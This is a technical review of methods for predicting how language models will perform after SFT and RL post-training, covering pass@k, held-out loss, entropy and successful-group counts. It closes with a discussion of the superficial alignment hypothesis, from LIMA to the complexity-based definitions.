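Developers often fine-tune several versions of a model and run RL on the one with the highest pass@1, which assumes that the score before RL predicts the score after it. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They ran SFT, then GRPO, and measured the final pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks.

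The best model after SFT was often not the best after RL. Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct kept improving during SFT for up to four passes through the same examples, but going beyond two passes did not further improve its score after GRPO. SFT substantially raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score but lowered the score it later reached with GRPO. SFT on short solutions, which resembled what the models already wrote, raised scores quickly but led to lower scores after RL than SFT on randomly chosen solutions.

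Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors. One is pass@64, since GRPO mostly makes occasional successes more reliable. The other is the loss on example solutions left out of SFT, which rises when a model begins to memorise its training examples. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each prediction and the final score, which is 1 when the two rank the models identically:

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
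|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't compare models fine-tuned on different datasets, because some datasets are easier to predict than others.

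Predicting the final score itself requires some finished RL runs. Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to a random half of the models and applied it to the other half. When the choice of examples varied, pass@64 explained 92% of the variation in final scores for Llama and 98% for Mistral, compared with 58% and 73% for pass@1. When the number of examples and passes over them varied, pass@64 explained 87% for Llama but only 57% for Mistral, where held-out loss explained 79%.

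These correlations leave out Qwen3, whose final scores hardly differed between versions. They also come from models that were instruction-tuned before the experiment. They show that pass@64 works well for choosing between fine-tuned versions of one model, which is easier than choosing between unrelated base models.

### Comparing checkpoints from pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and ran GRPO directly on base-model checkpoints saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL could already raise pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from about 2% to 18%. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, on both GSM8K and the harder MATH problems.

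Pass@k predicted a checkpoint's score after RL better than it predicted the gain from RL. A 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same text scored higher than the smaller model before and after RL, but its gain was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining, however, produced much larger gains on MATH.

Some reinforcement learning runs from checkpoints trained on 4 to 10 billion tokens never improved, depending on the random seed. Bansal and colleagues report the runs that worked, so for early checkpoints their curve predicts the score a run will reach if it succeeds, but doesn't predict how likely it is to succeed.

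Bansal and colleagues also found that the effect of RL on coverage depended on whether SFT came first. On GSM8K, direct RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after SFT raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that SFT, not RL, narrows the distribution. This seems to conflict with Yue and colleagues' finding that direct RL on Qwen2.5-7B lowered pass@256. However, Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and base models often overtake RL-trained models only at larger k. Qwen2.5 had also probably seen question-and-answer data during pretraining, so it may have behaved more like a fine-tuned model. Either way, a forecaster who has only the base model's samples needs to know whether SFT will come before RL.

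Pretraining loss is cheaper still, because it requires no sampling. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They took checkpoints of four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, through SFT on lines of possible moves and then GRPO on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Within the range they tested, pass@1 roughly followed

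R(C) = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

where C is the compute spent on RL, R_ref is the score at a reference amount C_ref, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase. For example, a model that scores 30% at C_ref and has a B of 5 points would reach 40% with a hundred times as much compute.

Checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss had a higher R_ref. The rank correlation between the two had a magnitude of 0.93 when the reference was 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, and 0.99 when it was 10²⁰. Pretraining loss predicted the score after a long RL run more closely than it predicted the score just before RL. The slope B was higher for models that had seen more pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84).

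The chess models shared an architecture and learned from the same collection of games, so their loss and coverage probably improved together. This may explain why loss predicted the result of reinforcement learning, despite the theoretical case for using coverage instead. Loss would be much less informative for two models pretrained on different text. Shen and colleagues also found that loss was predictive in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints from a single run of a 1-billion-parameter model. That is a weak test of loss in particular, since almost any measurement that improves steadily during pretraining would put the checkpoints in the same order.

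The formula worked poorly on easy puzzles, where strong models were close to the maximum score, and it predicts only pass@1. In the larger chess models, pass@16 stayed almost flat during RL.

### How much entropy is left

RL needs some variety among a model's attempts, because it learns by comparing them. One measure of variety is entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ p × ln p

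The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and 0.69 nats when two tokens have half each.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Average entropy fell quickly in every run, and the models made about three quarters of their gains in the first twelfth of training. The validation score R closely followed the curve

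R = −a × exp(H) + b

with different constants a and b for each model and dataset. Suppose a is 10 points and b is 60. The score is then about 33 when the entropy is 1 nat and 44 when it is 0.5, and it can't exceed 50, its value when no entropy is left.

Cui and colleagues fitted a and b to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, then predicted the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. This forecast requires starting the RL run, because the base model alone gives only one pair of values for H and R, which can't determine both a and b. Since a and b changed smoothly with model size in Qwen2.5, a forecaster could instead extrapolate them from smaller models in the same family, but would first have to run RL on those models.

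The maximum score, b − a, also depends on the training method. When Cui and colleagues limited the updates that reduced entropy most, their models kept exploring and reached higher scores. They acknowledge that other researchers have seen different entropy patterns, so the curve may not hold for every model or kind of data.

A low entropy before RL could at least warn of trouble. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on programming solutions for different lengths of time, then gave every version the same 400 steps of GRPO. They measured entropy only at the first token of the response, which takes one pass through the model for each prompt. These are averages over three random seeds:

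| Passes in SFT | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before | Peak pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after, separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 nats | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 nats | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 nats | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 nats | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 nats | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

Longer SFT raised pass@1 but lowered the peak that GRPO later reached. In one run from the longest-trained version, pass@1 fell to 2% by step 200. At that rate, about 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. The SFT versions had similar pass@64 scores before GRPO, between 89.7% and 93.2%, so Kang and colleagues' predictor would have had little basis for telling them apart.

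Aphale and Liu suggest treating any checkpoint with entropy below 0.18 nats as high-risk. Their slides call entropy a better guide than pass@k, but the results support this only weakly. The rank correlation with peak pass@10 was 0.69 for entropy and −0.75 for pass@1, so pass@1 was slightly more informative, provided one knew that higher values predicted a lower peak. The gap between the shortest and longest SFT also fell from 32.5 points to 4.4 in the separate test, which used 128 samples per problem. In the run that Aphale and Liu used to set the cut-off, the version with 1.9 passes of SFT fell below it but did best in the separate test, while the version with 3.8 passes was above it but did second worst.

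The 0.18 cut-off comes from this one model. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B stayed above it after the same SFT, and GRPO slightly improved all four versions tested. This is consistent with the warning but doesn't show that 0.18 is the right cut-off for other models.

High entropy before reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a good result either. Aphale and Liu tried to restore entropy with label smoothing, a form of SFT that spreads a little probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. The resulting model had a pass@1 of 60% before GRPO, by far the highest in the study, but its pass@10 during GRPO never exceeded 21.4%. Randomness helps only if it leads to plausible alternative solutions, which entropy alone doesn't measure.

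### Changing a behaviour's frequency before RL

A measured property can correlate with the result of RL across checkpoints without causing it. Researchers can test whether the property causes the result by changing it and then running the same RL.

Clay and colleagues did this in their film-quotation experiment, using SFT either to raise or to suppress a model's probability of producing the quotation before RL began. The table gives its rate before and after RL:

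| Model | Suppressed | Unmodified | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% → 0% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

Although Qwen3-8B was the largest of the four models, it learned nothing until SFT made the quotation likely enough to sample. Every model that started at 3.5% or more succeeded, and every model that started below 0.5% ended at 10% or less.

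The 3.5% figure is not a general threshold. In a second experiment, Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which it solved in 3.9% of attempts before training. With a reward only for the right answer, it reached 10.2%. When SFT first raised the starting rate to 26.6%, it reached 85.9%. The two experiments may differ because every success with the quotation reinforces the same string of words, while successful solutions to a mathematics problem can vary.

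The reward mattered as much as the starting rate. The unmodified model reached 92.2% on the same problem when another model gave it partial credit for five intermediate steps. Forecasting such a run would require counting partial successes in the samples as well as complete ones.

How a base model works through problems can also help predict the result of RL when its success rate doesn't. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as using 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of the same RL training, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

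Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for four behaviors in the base models' samples: checking results, abandoning a failed approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. Because the two models differ in many other ways, the researchers also fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviors written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen during RL.

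Llama did equally well after SFT on examples that used the habits, whether their answers were right or wrong. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens did not help, so the benefit did not come simply from writing more. Further pretraining on mathematical web text selected for the same habits also let Llama match Qwen.

This is good evidence that the habits caused the difference in Countdown, where a player can try one combination after another. It is less clear how well the habits would predict success in tasks that depend more on knowledge. The study also did not establish how often a habit must appear before RL can use it.

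### Counting the groups that contain a success

GRPO learns nothing from a group of samples without a success. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) therefore used the expected number of groups with at least one success to predict whether a run would learn a rare behaviour.

They built a puzzle world in which an agent must remove obstacles, such as a locked chest, to leave a room. Two tools lie beside each obstacle. The usual tool, for example a key, works in 80% of attempts. For a reliable rule, however, about 5% of puzzles have a changed obstacle, on which the key never works and only the other tool does. All failures look the same, so after k failures with the key, the probability that the obstacle has changed is

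0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

The probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If the agent has one try left, switching tools is better once the probability exceeds 44%, so it should switch after the second failure.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written games and controlled how often players in those games switched in time. The share of players who switched in time after two failures ranged from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO, using 102,400 attempts per run.

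Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch tools for all nine kinds of obstacle tested, 138 learned it for none, and 19 learned it for some. When a run succeeded, the model switched even on obstacles where it had almost never tried the second tool. When switching was too rare to learn, RL made it rarer, because the usual tool kept earning rewards.

To predict which runs would take off, meaning that they learned to switch for more than half of the obstacles, the researchers calculated

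D = Σᵢ r × [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ]

Here qᵢ is the base model's chance of switching in time and winning in one attempt at problem i, N is the number of attempts per group, and r is the number of times each problem appears. The term in square brackets is the chance that a group contains a success, so D is the expected number of successful groups. Across 400 runs, the chance of taking off was roughly

1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 × log₁₀ D))

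which gives about 10% at 10 successful groups, 50% at 35, and 90% at 80.

Suppose a behaviour succeeds in one attempt in 10,000 on every problem, and the run has 25,600 groups of four attempts. Each group has about a 0.0004 chance of containing a success, so D is about 10, and about one run in ten would take off. With four times as many groups, D is 41 and the chance of taking off rises to 58%. With eight times as many, that chance is 91%.

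Dividing the same 102,400 attempts into groups of 256 would hardly change this example, because two successes would rarely fall into the same group. Group size matters when successes are concentrated in a few problems. Suppose the behaviour can succeed on only 5% of problems, and succeeds in 2% of attempts at those. Groups of four cover 25,600 problems, of which 1,280 are suitable, and D is about 99. Groups of 256 cover only 400 problems, of which 20 are suitable, so D can't exceed 20 however many successes each group contains. The predicted chance that a run takes off falls from 96% to 25%. In the puzzle world, nine of ten runs took off with groups of four, but only one of ten with groups of 256.

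Allowing more attempts helped about as much as the count predicted. No run had learned one of the switches with the normal number of attempts. With four or eight times as many, 15 of 20 runs began to learn it, compared with a prediction of 15.1. The 400 runs used for the curve appear to include these 20, so the close match is not an independent test.

Repeating problems helped more than the formula predicted. With the number of groups held constant, six of ten runs took off when each problem appeared once, and all ten did when each appeared 32 times. The formula predicted about six in both cases because it uses the base model's success rates, but success rates rise as the model practises a problem. Restarting from the base model lost this progress. Nine of ten seeds took off when the whole budget went to one run, but only three did when it was split into eight shorter runs.

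The threshold of 35 groups is specific to this world and training recipe. In 910 runs with different optimisers, learning rates, model sizes and versions of GRPO, the number of successful groups always predicted success better than the number of successful attempts or the number of problems solved, but the threshold changed. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser raised it to two to three times as many groups, and dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, raised it to about one and a half times as many.

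Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried to predict the threshold for a recipe they had left out of the fit. The prediction worked when the recipe's settings lay between those of other recipes, but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes. A developer with a new recipe would therefore need some trial runs to find its threshold.

Estimating D is also difficult when the behaviour is rare. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mostly calculated the probabilities directly from the model, which was practical because each move came from a short list. In the example with groups of four, a single success in 10,000 ordinary samples gives a 95% interval for D of 0.3 to 57, and for the chance of taking off, a range from almost zero to 76%. Ten successes in 100,000 samples would still leave that chance anywhere from about 3% to 24%, and drawing those samples would take nearly as many attempts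 as the training run itself.

The largest model in these RL experiments had 85 million parameters. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wanted to try the count on OLMo-3-7B, but the model made too many invalid moves to play complete games. The count also predicts only whether a rare behaviour will take hold, not whether training will remain stable. Aphale and Liu's longest-trained Qwen model collapsed even though it had solved 18.7% of problems before GRPO, enough for most groups to contain a success if the problems were equally difficult.

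### The predictors compared

| Predictor | What to sample or measure | What it predicted | How far it has been tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@64 after SFT (Kang and colleagues) | At least 64 attempts per problem, plus some finished RL runs to predict exact scores | Ranking and pass@1 after RL | Fine-tuned versions of two instruction-tuned models, mathematics only |
| Held-out loss after SFT (Kang and colleagues) | Probabilities of unseen example solutions, no sampling | Ranking and pass@1 after RL | The same two models, only within one SFT dataset |
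| Base model's pass@k (Bansal and colleagues) | Up to 32 or more attempts per test problem | Pass@k after direct RL | Checkpoints with 1 and 4 billion parameters, mathematics, some failed runs left out |
| Pretraining loss (Shen and colleagues) | Probabilities of held-out text, no sampling | Pass@1 at a given amount of RL compute | Chess models of four sizes and one mathematics model, all with SFT before RL |
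| Entropy during RL (Cui and colleagues) | Entropy and scores from the first 36 RL steps, or from smaller trained models | Later scores in the same run | Curves fitted to 11 base models, early forecasts tested on the Qwen2.5 family |
| Entropy before RL (Aphale and Liu) | Next-token probabilities at the start of the response | Risk of collapse during GRPO | Two programming models, with a cut-off set on one of them |
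| Reasoning habits (Gandhi and colleagues) | Full responses, labelled by another model | Which model would improve more | Mainly two 3-billion-parameter models on one number game, including experiments that added the habits |
| Starting probability (Clay and colleagues) | Enough samples to see the target behaviour several times | Whether RL would make it common | One quotation in four models and one AIME problem in another |
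| Expected successful groups (Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues) | Success rate on each training problem, plus group size, repeats and budget | Whether a run would learn a rare behaviour | More than 1,000 runs in one puzzle world, with models of up to 85 million parameters |

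## The superficial alignment hypothesis

Most of these predictors concern problems with checkable answers. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in 2023, there would be little left to predict about how an assistant talks to its users, because the base model already has the knowledge and post-training only changes how the model presents it.

### LIMA

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that "alignment", their word for post-training, teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use with people. They reasoned that, if so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

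"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing set of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses were all in one helpful style.

For each of 300 new prompts, crowd workers compared LIMA's response with one from another model of the time. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. In the other 57% of comparisons with GPT-4, they preferred GPT-4's response. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

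In a separate test with a 7B model, training on 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the ratings ChatGPT gave its replies, but filtering the examples for quality did. Adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations from 45% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to converse during pretraining.

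The human comparisons could not show that post-training adds no abilities. Most of the requests were open-ended and workers chose the response they preferred, so they could have picked a less accurate response for its tone or layout. Zhou and colleagues did not test mathematics or programming against known answers. They also acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and it responded safely to only six of ten prompts with malicious intent.

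Zhou and colleagues found that the loss on held-out answers rose during fine-tuning while the model's responses got better, so they had to choose a checkpoint by reading its output. Held-out loss would therefore have been misleading as a basis for forecasting here, although it predicted the result of reinforcement learning well in Kang and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

### Comparing models token by token

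Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had a post-trained model answer a question, always taking its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the post-trained model's next token. They called a position "shifted" if that token was outside the base model's top three.

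Llama 2 7B ranked 77.7% of its chat version's tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as greetings, list markers, "However", and the openings of apologies and refusals. Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. The two models differed most near the start of a response and agreed more as it went on.

This method measures how well the base model continues a good answer that another model has begun, not how often it would write one itself. If 7.8% of tokens are shifted, a 200-token response has about 16 shifted positions. Each shifted token ranks outside the base model's top three, so its probability is at most 25%, and the base model would write that exact response at most once in four billion samples. It might give the same information in other words, but a forecaster can't work out how often from the share of shifted tokens.

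Lin and colleagues also tried to make base models behave like assistants without further training. Their prompt, URIAL, contains general instructions and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. Other models rated the responses from 1 to 5. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its fine-tuned version, and Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for its chat version. Llama 2 7B scored slightly below its chat version. All these open models were weak at mathematics and programming, and Lin and colleagues thought such tasks might still need training.

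Prompting did less well in later tests. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, which scores the first reply and a follow-up from 1 to 10:

| Base model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, post-trained | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
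| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat post-training only on first replies, and only for the two models in the table that Lin and colleagues had also used. It is weak on follow-up questions partly because its examples contain none. With two-turn examples, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, but its post-trained version scored 7.73.

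Some of URIAL's success also came from the sampling settings. With temperature 0 and a penalty on repetition, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies with no examples, and 7.00 with URIAL. Temperature strongly affected the base model's score but hardly affected the post-trained model's. A forecaster who samples a base model at temperature 1 could therefore underestimate how close it is to being a usable assistant.

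### When a few tokens decide the answer

Lin and colleagues studied chat models that predate the long reasoning models of 2025. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of comparison to a 32B reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They measured how often the token it chose differed from a 1.5B base model's top choice. The rate dropped to about 20% early in the response, then rose to around 30% and stayed there. The differences clustered at the starts of sentences, with words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively".

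The two models differed in size as well as training, but a 1.5B reasoning model agreed closely with the 32B one from the start, so size alone probably doesn't explain the result. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following.

A word like "Wait" can affect accuracy as well as style, because it can start a check that finds a mistake. *Sparse but Critical* tested how much such choices matter with a token-swapping experiment like Zhang and colleagues', using Qwen2.5-32B and versions of it trained with RLVR. The trained model supplied the next token only where the two models' distributions differed by more than a set amount. Replacing 7.8% of the base model's tokens with choices from the DAPO-trained model raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8% to over 44%, about the trained model's own score. Replacing 10% of the tokens in the trained model's solutions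 with base-model choices lowered its accuracy to about 8%.

The substituted base-model tokens mostly looked reasonable to a human reader. Even at the positions where the distributions differed most, over 80% of the DAPO model's top-ranked tokens were among the base model's top three. By Lin and colleagues' measure, this training would look at least as superficial as chat tuning, yet it made the model more than five times as accurate. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise recovered the accuracy of RLVR-trained models by replacing a small set of tokens.

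### Style is learned first

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with definite answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, in mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that need several facts. Scores roughly followed

score ∝ D^(1/b)

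where D is the number of examples and b depends on the model and task. With b = 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. This can't continue once a score nears 100%, but it is very different from the plateau that Zhou and colleagues saw in ChatGPT's ratings.

To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the school word problems, formatting errors had largely stopped falling after 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500. Format and reasoning overlap somewhat here, because the training solutions split each problem into smaller questions, which is both a format and a way to reason. Still, the models had mostly adopted this format after 100 examples and kept getting better at using it.

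They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 from GSM8K. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA version on 84.4% of the problems and the GSM8K version on only 0.24%. This overwhelming preference for the much less accurate model is the strongest evidence against relying on preference comparisons.

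In another experiment, they asked the model about 100 news events that happened after its training data ended. Some questions needed only the new fact, while others needed a further step, such as naming the father of the singer in the news. Given the relevant fact in the prompt, the base model correctly answered 49% of the direct questions and 34% of the two-step questions. A version fine-tuned on older two-step questions correctly answered 86% and 71%.

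Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that post-training helps models take in new knowledge. However, the base model failed half of the direct questions even when given the fact, so much of its difficulty must have come from using or presenting information it had. Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples alone raised the two-step score from 34% to 48%, more than a third of the total gain.

The most useful result for forecasters may be that whichever base model started out better at a task stayed ahead as the number of examples grew. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) extended the range to between 50,000 and 400,000 examples, using a 1B model they had pretrained themselves. Its mathematics scores kept rising, with diminishing returns, while its scores on other kinds of reasoning fluctuated or fell.

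### Drawing out abilities without calling them superficial

Lambert objects to the word "superficial" but agrees that most of the ability comes from the base model. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours in the base model. He compares it to Formula 1, where a team starts the year with a new chassis and engine, then gains much speed by adjusting the rest of the car. His team raised the average evaluation score of its OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

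Lambert thinks Zhou and colleagues were right that a few examples can change a model substantially, but drew the wrong lesson about performance. Base models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems start to write long chains of reasoning and improve on a broad set of other tests. He also points out that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can achieve more than SFT on millions of worked solutions. He takes this as evidence that the behaviour was already latent and that training reinforced it.

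This view is hard to test. Lambert writes that it is often safer to assume a model was exposed to a skill in pretraining, because researchers can rarely tell when a skill is entirely new. Unless "latent" is defined in a measurable way, such as a skill appearing within 10,000 samples from the base model, almost any gain can count as elicitation. The OLMoE result, for example, would look the same if post-training had taught new skills.

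### Measuring superficiality in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition that avoids words such as "knowledge" and "style". In their framework, a task T consists of a set of possible inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a score of δ is

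C(T, δ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ

The complexity given a model with weights θ is

C(T, δ | θ) = length in bits of the shortest such program that can read θ

The weights don't count towards the program's length. The difference between the two complexities, C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task. A model is adaptable to the task within b bits if C(T, δ | θ) is at most b.

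Without a language model, a program that scores 90% on school word problems would have to contain rules for understanding English and planning a solution, so it would presumably be very long. With access to a model's weights, it might need only a good prompt and a few lines of code. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis as the claim that a short program is enough to adapt a pretrained model to many useful tasks of high complexity.

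This definition lets them compare three kinds of evidence that had seemed unrelated:

- **Training data.** If a few examples are enough for fine-tuning, the program can contain those examples and the code to train on them. The program compresses the examples using the model's own predictions, so text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A 200-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 takes 200 bits. At 0.1, it would take 664.
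- **Changed parameters.** If a small adapter (a set of extra weights added to the model) is enough, the program can contain the adapter. At 16 bits per weight, an adapter with a million weights takes 2 megabytes.
- **Prompts.** If a prompt is enough, the program can contain the prompt, compressed in the same way as training data.

Each program's size also includes its Python script, but not standard software libraries. The work of finding the program doesn't count either, so an adapter trained on all 395,000 mathematics examples adds only the size of its weights.

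### Kilobytes for high scores

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many such programs with SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, using each model as it was at the end of its first stage of pretraining. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether responses follow rules such as avoiding commas.

The models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems without adaptation. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) brought Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. Most of a program this short is ordinary code, since the script for a prompting method alone takes 3,704 bits. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. In translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score, which measures similarity to reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. The models reached their best IFEval scores with programs slightly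 longer than 1.25 megabytes.

Prompts usually did best among the shortest programs, fine-tuning on a few examples did best at medium lengths, and adapters did best among the longest.

They then compared pretrained checkpoints with randomly initialised and fully post-trained ones. A randomly initialised Olmo3 7B reached at most 1.1% on GSM8K with any program they tried, while the pretrained model reached 67.6%. The pretrained model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes for its best GSM8K score and about 3 megabytes for its best IFEval score. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Post-training also raised the best score, for example from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K for SmolLM3.

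Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high scores reachable, though sometimes only with long programs, and that post-training makes the programs needed much shorter. They acknowledge that both models' post-training data included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the effect.

### Where the definition falls short

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so all these figures are upper bounds, and they can be very loose. SmolLM3 reached its best pretrained GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, the size of all its roughly three billion weights stored at 16 bits each. A program that large contains a complete new model and doesn't need the pretrained one. A program could instead contain the fine-tuning data, which takes only about 4 megabytes, and repeat the same training. If the training can be repeated exactly,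 this program produces the same model and is more than 1,000 times shorter. The 6.2-gigabyte figure is therefore weak evidence that pretrained models need long programs.

A behaviour with a short program can also be rare in the base model's samples. An instruction to answer every question in Latin takes very few bits, but without it, a base model given English questions might not produce one Latin answer in a million samples, so the behaviour's tail mass could be almost zero.

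Conversely, a task can look easy to reach when measured by pass@k even though its complexity is high. Suppose the task is to answer a million yes/no questions whose answers follow no pattern, and the base model guesses. Half of its samples for each question are correct, so ten samples almost always include a correct answer. But a program that answers every question correctly needs about a million bits, because it has to store the answers.

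The definition also doesn't limit how long a program may run. A short program could contain a set of problems, their answers and the code for GRPO, and do a whole reinforcement learning run before answering its first question. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run used roughly 200,000 questions. At 400 bits for each question and its answer, they would fit in 10 megabytes, but the run took more than five million attempts. For a developer who has to pay for those attempts, program length is a poor measure of how much training the model needs.

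Finally, researchers have not agreed on the length at which adaptation stops being superficial, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to choose one. If the standard is the size of the pretraining data, almost any adaptation counts as superficial. Olmo3 7B's pretraining data came to about 23.7 terabytes, and all of its post-training data came to 180 gigabytes, less than 1% of that.

Other definitions can give the opposite answer. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial only what retraining the output layer can add to a model, and by that standard GSM8K requires more than superficial knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to restrict the term this way, and found that retraining the output layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate.

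### The version that survives

The claim that post-training teaches only style is false for reasoning. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, reasoning errors kept falling long after the models had learned the format, and RLVR can multiply a model's accuracy by changing a small share of the tokens it generates.

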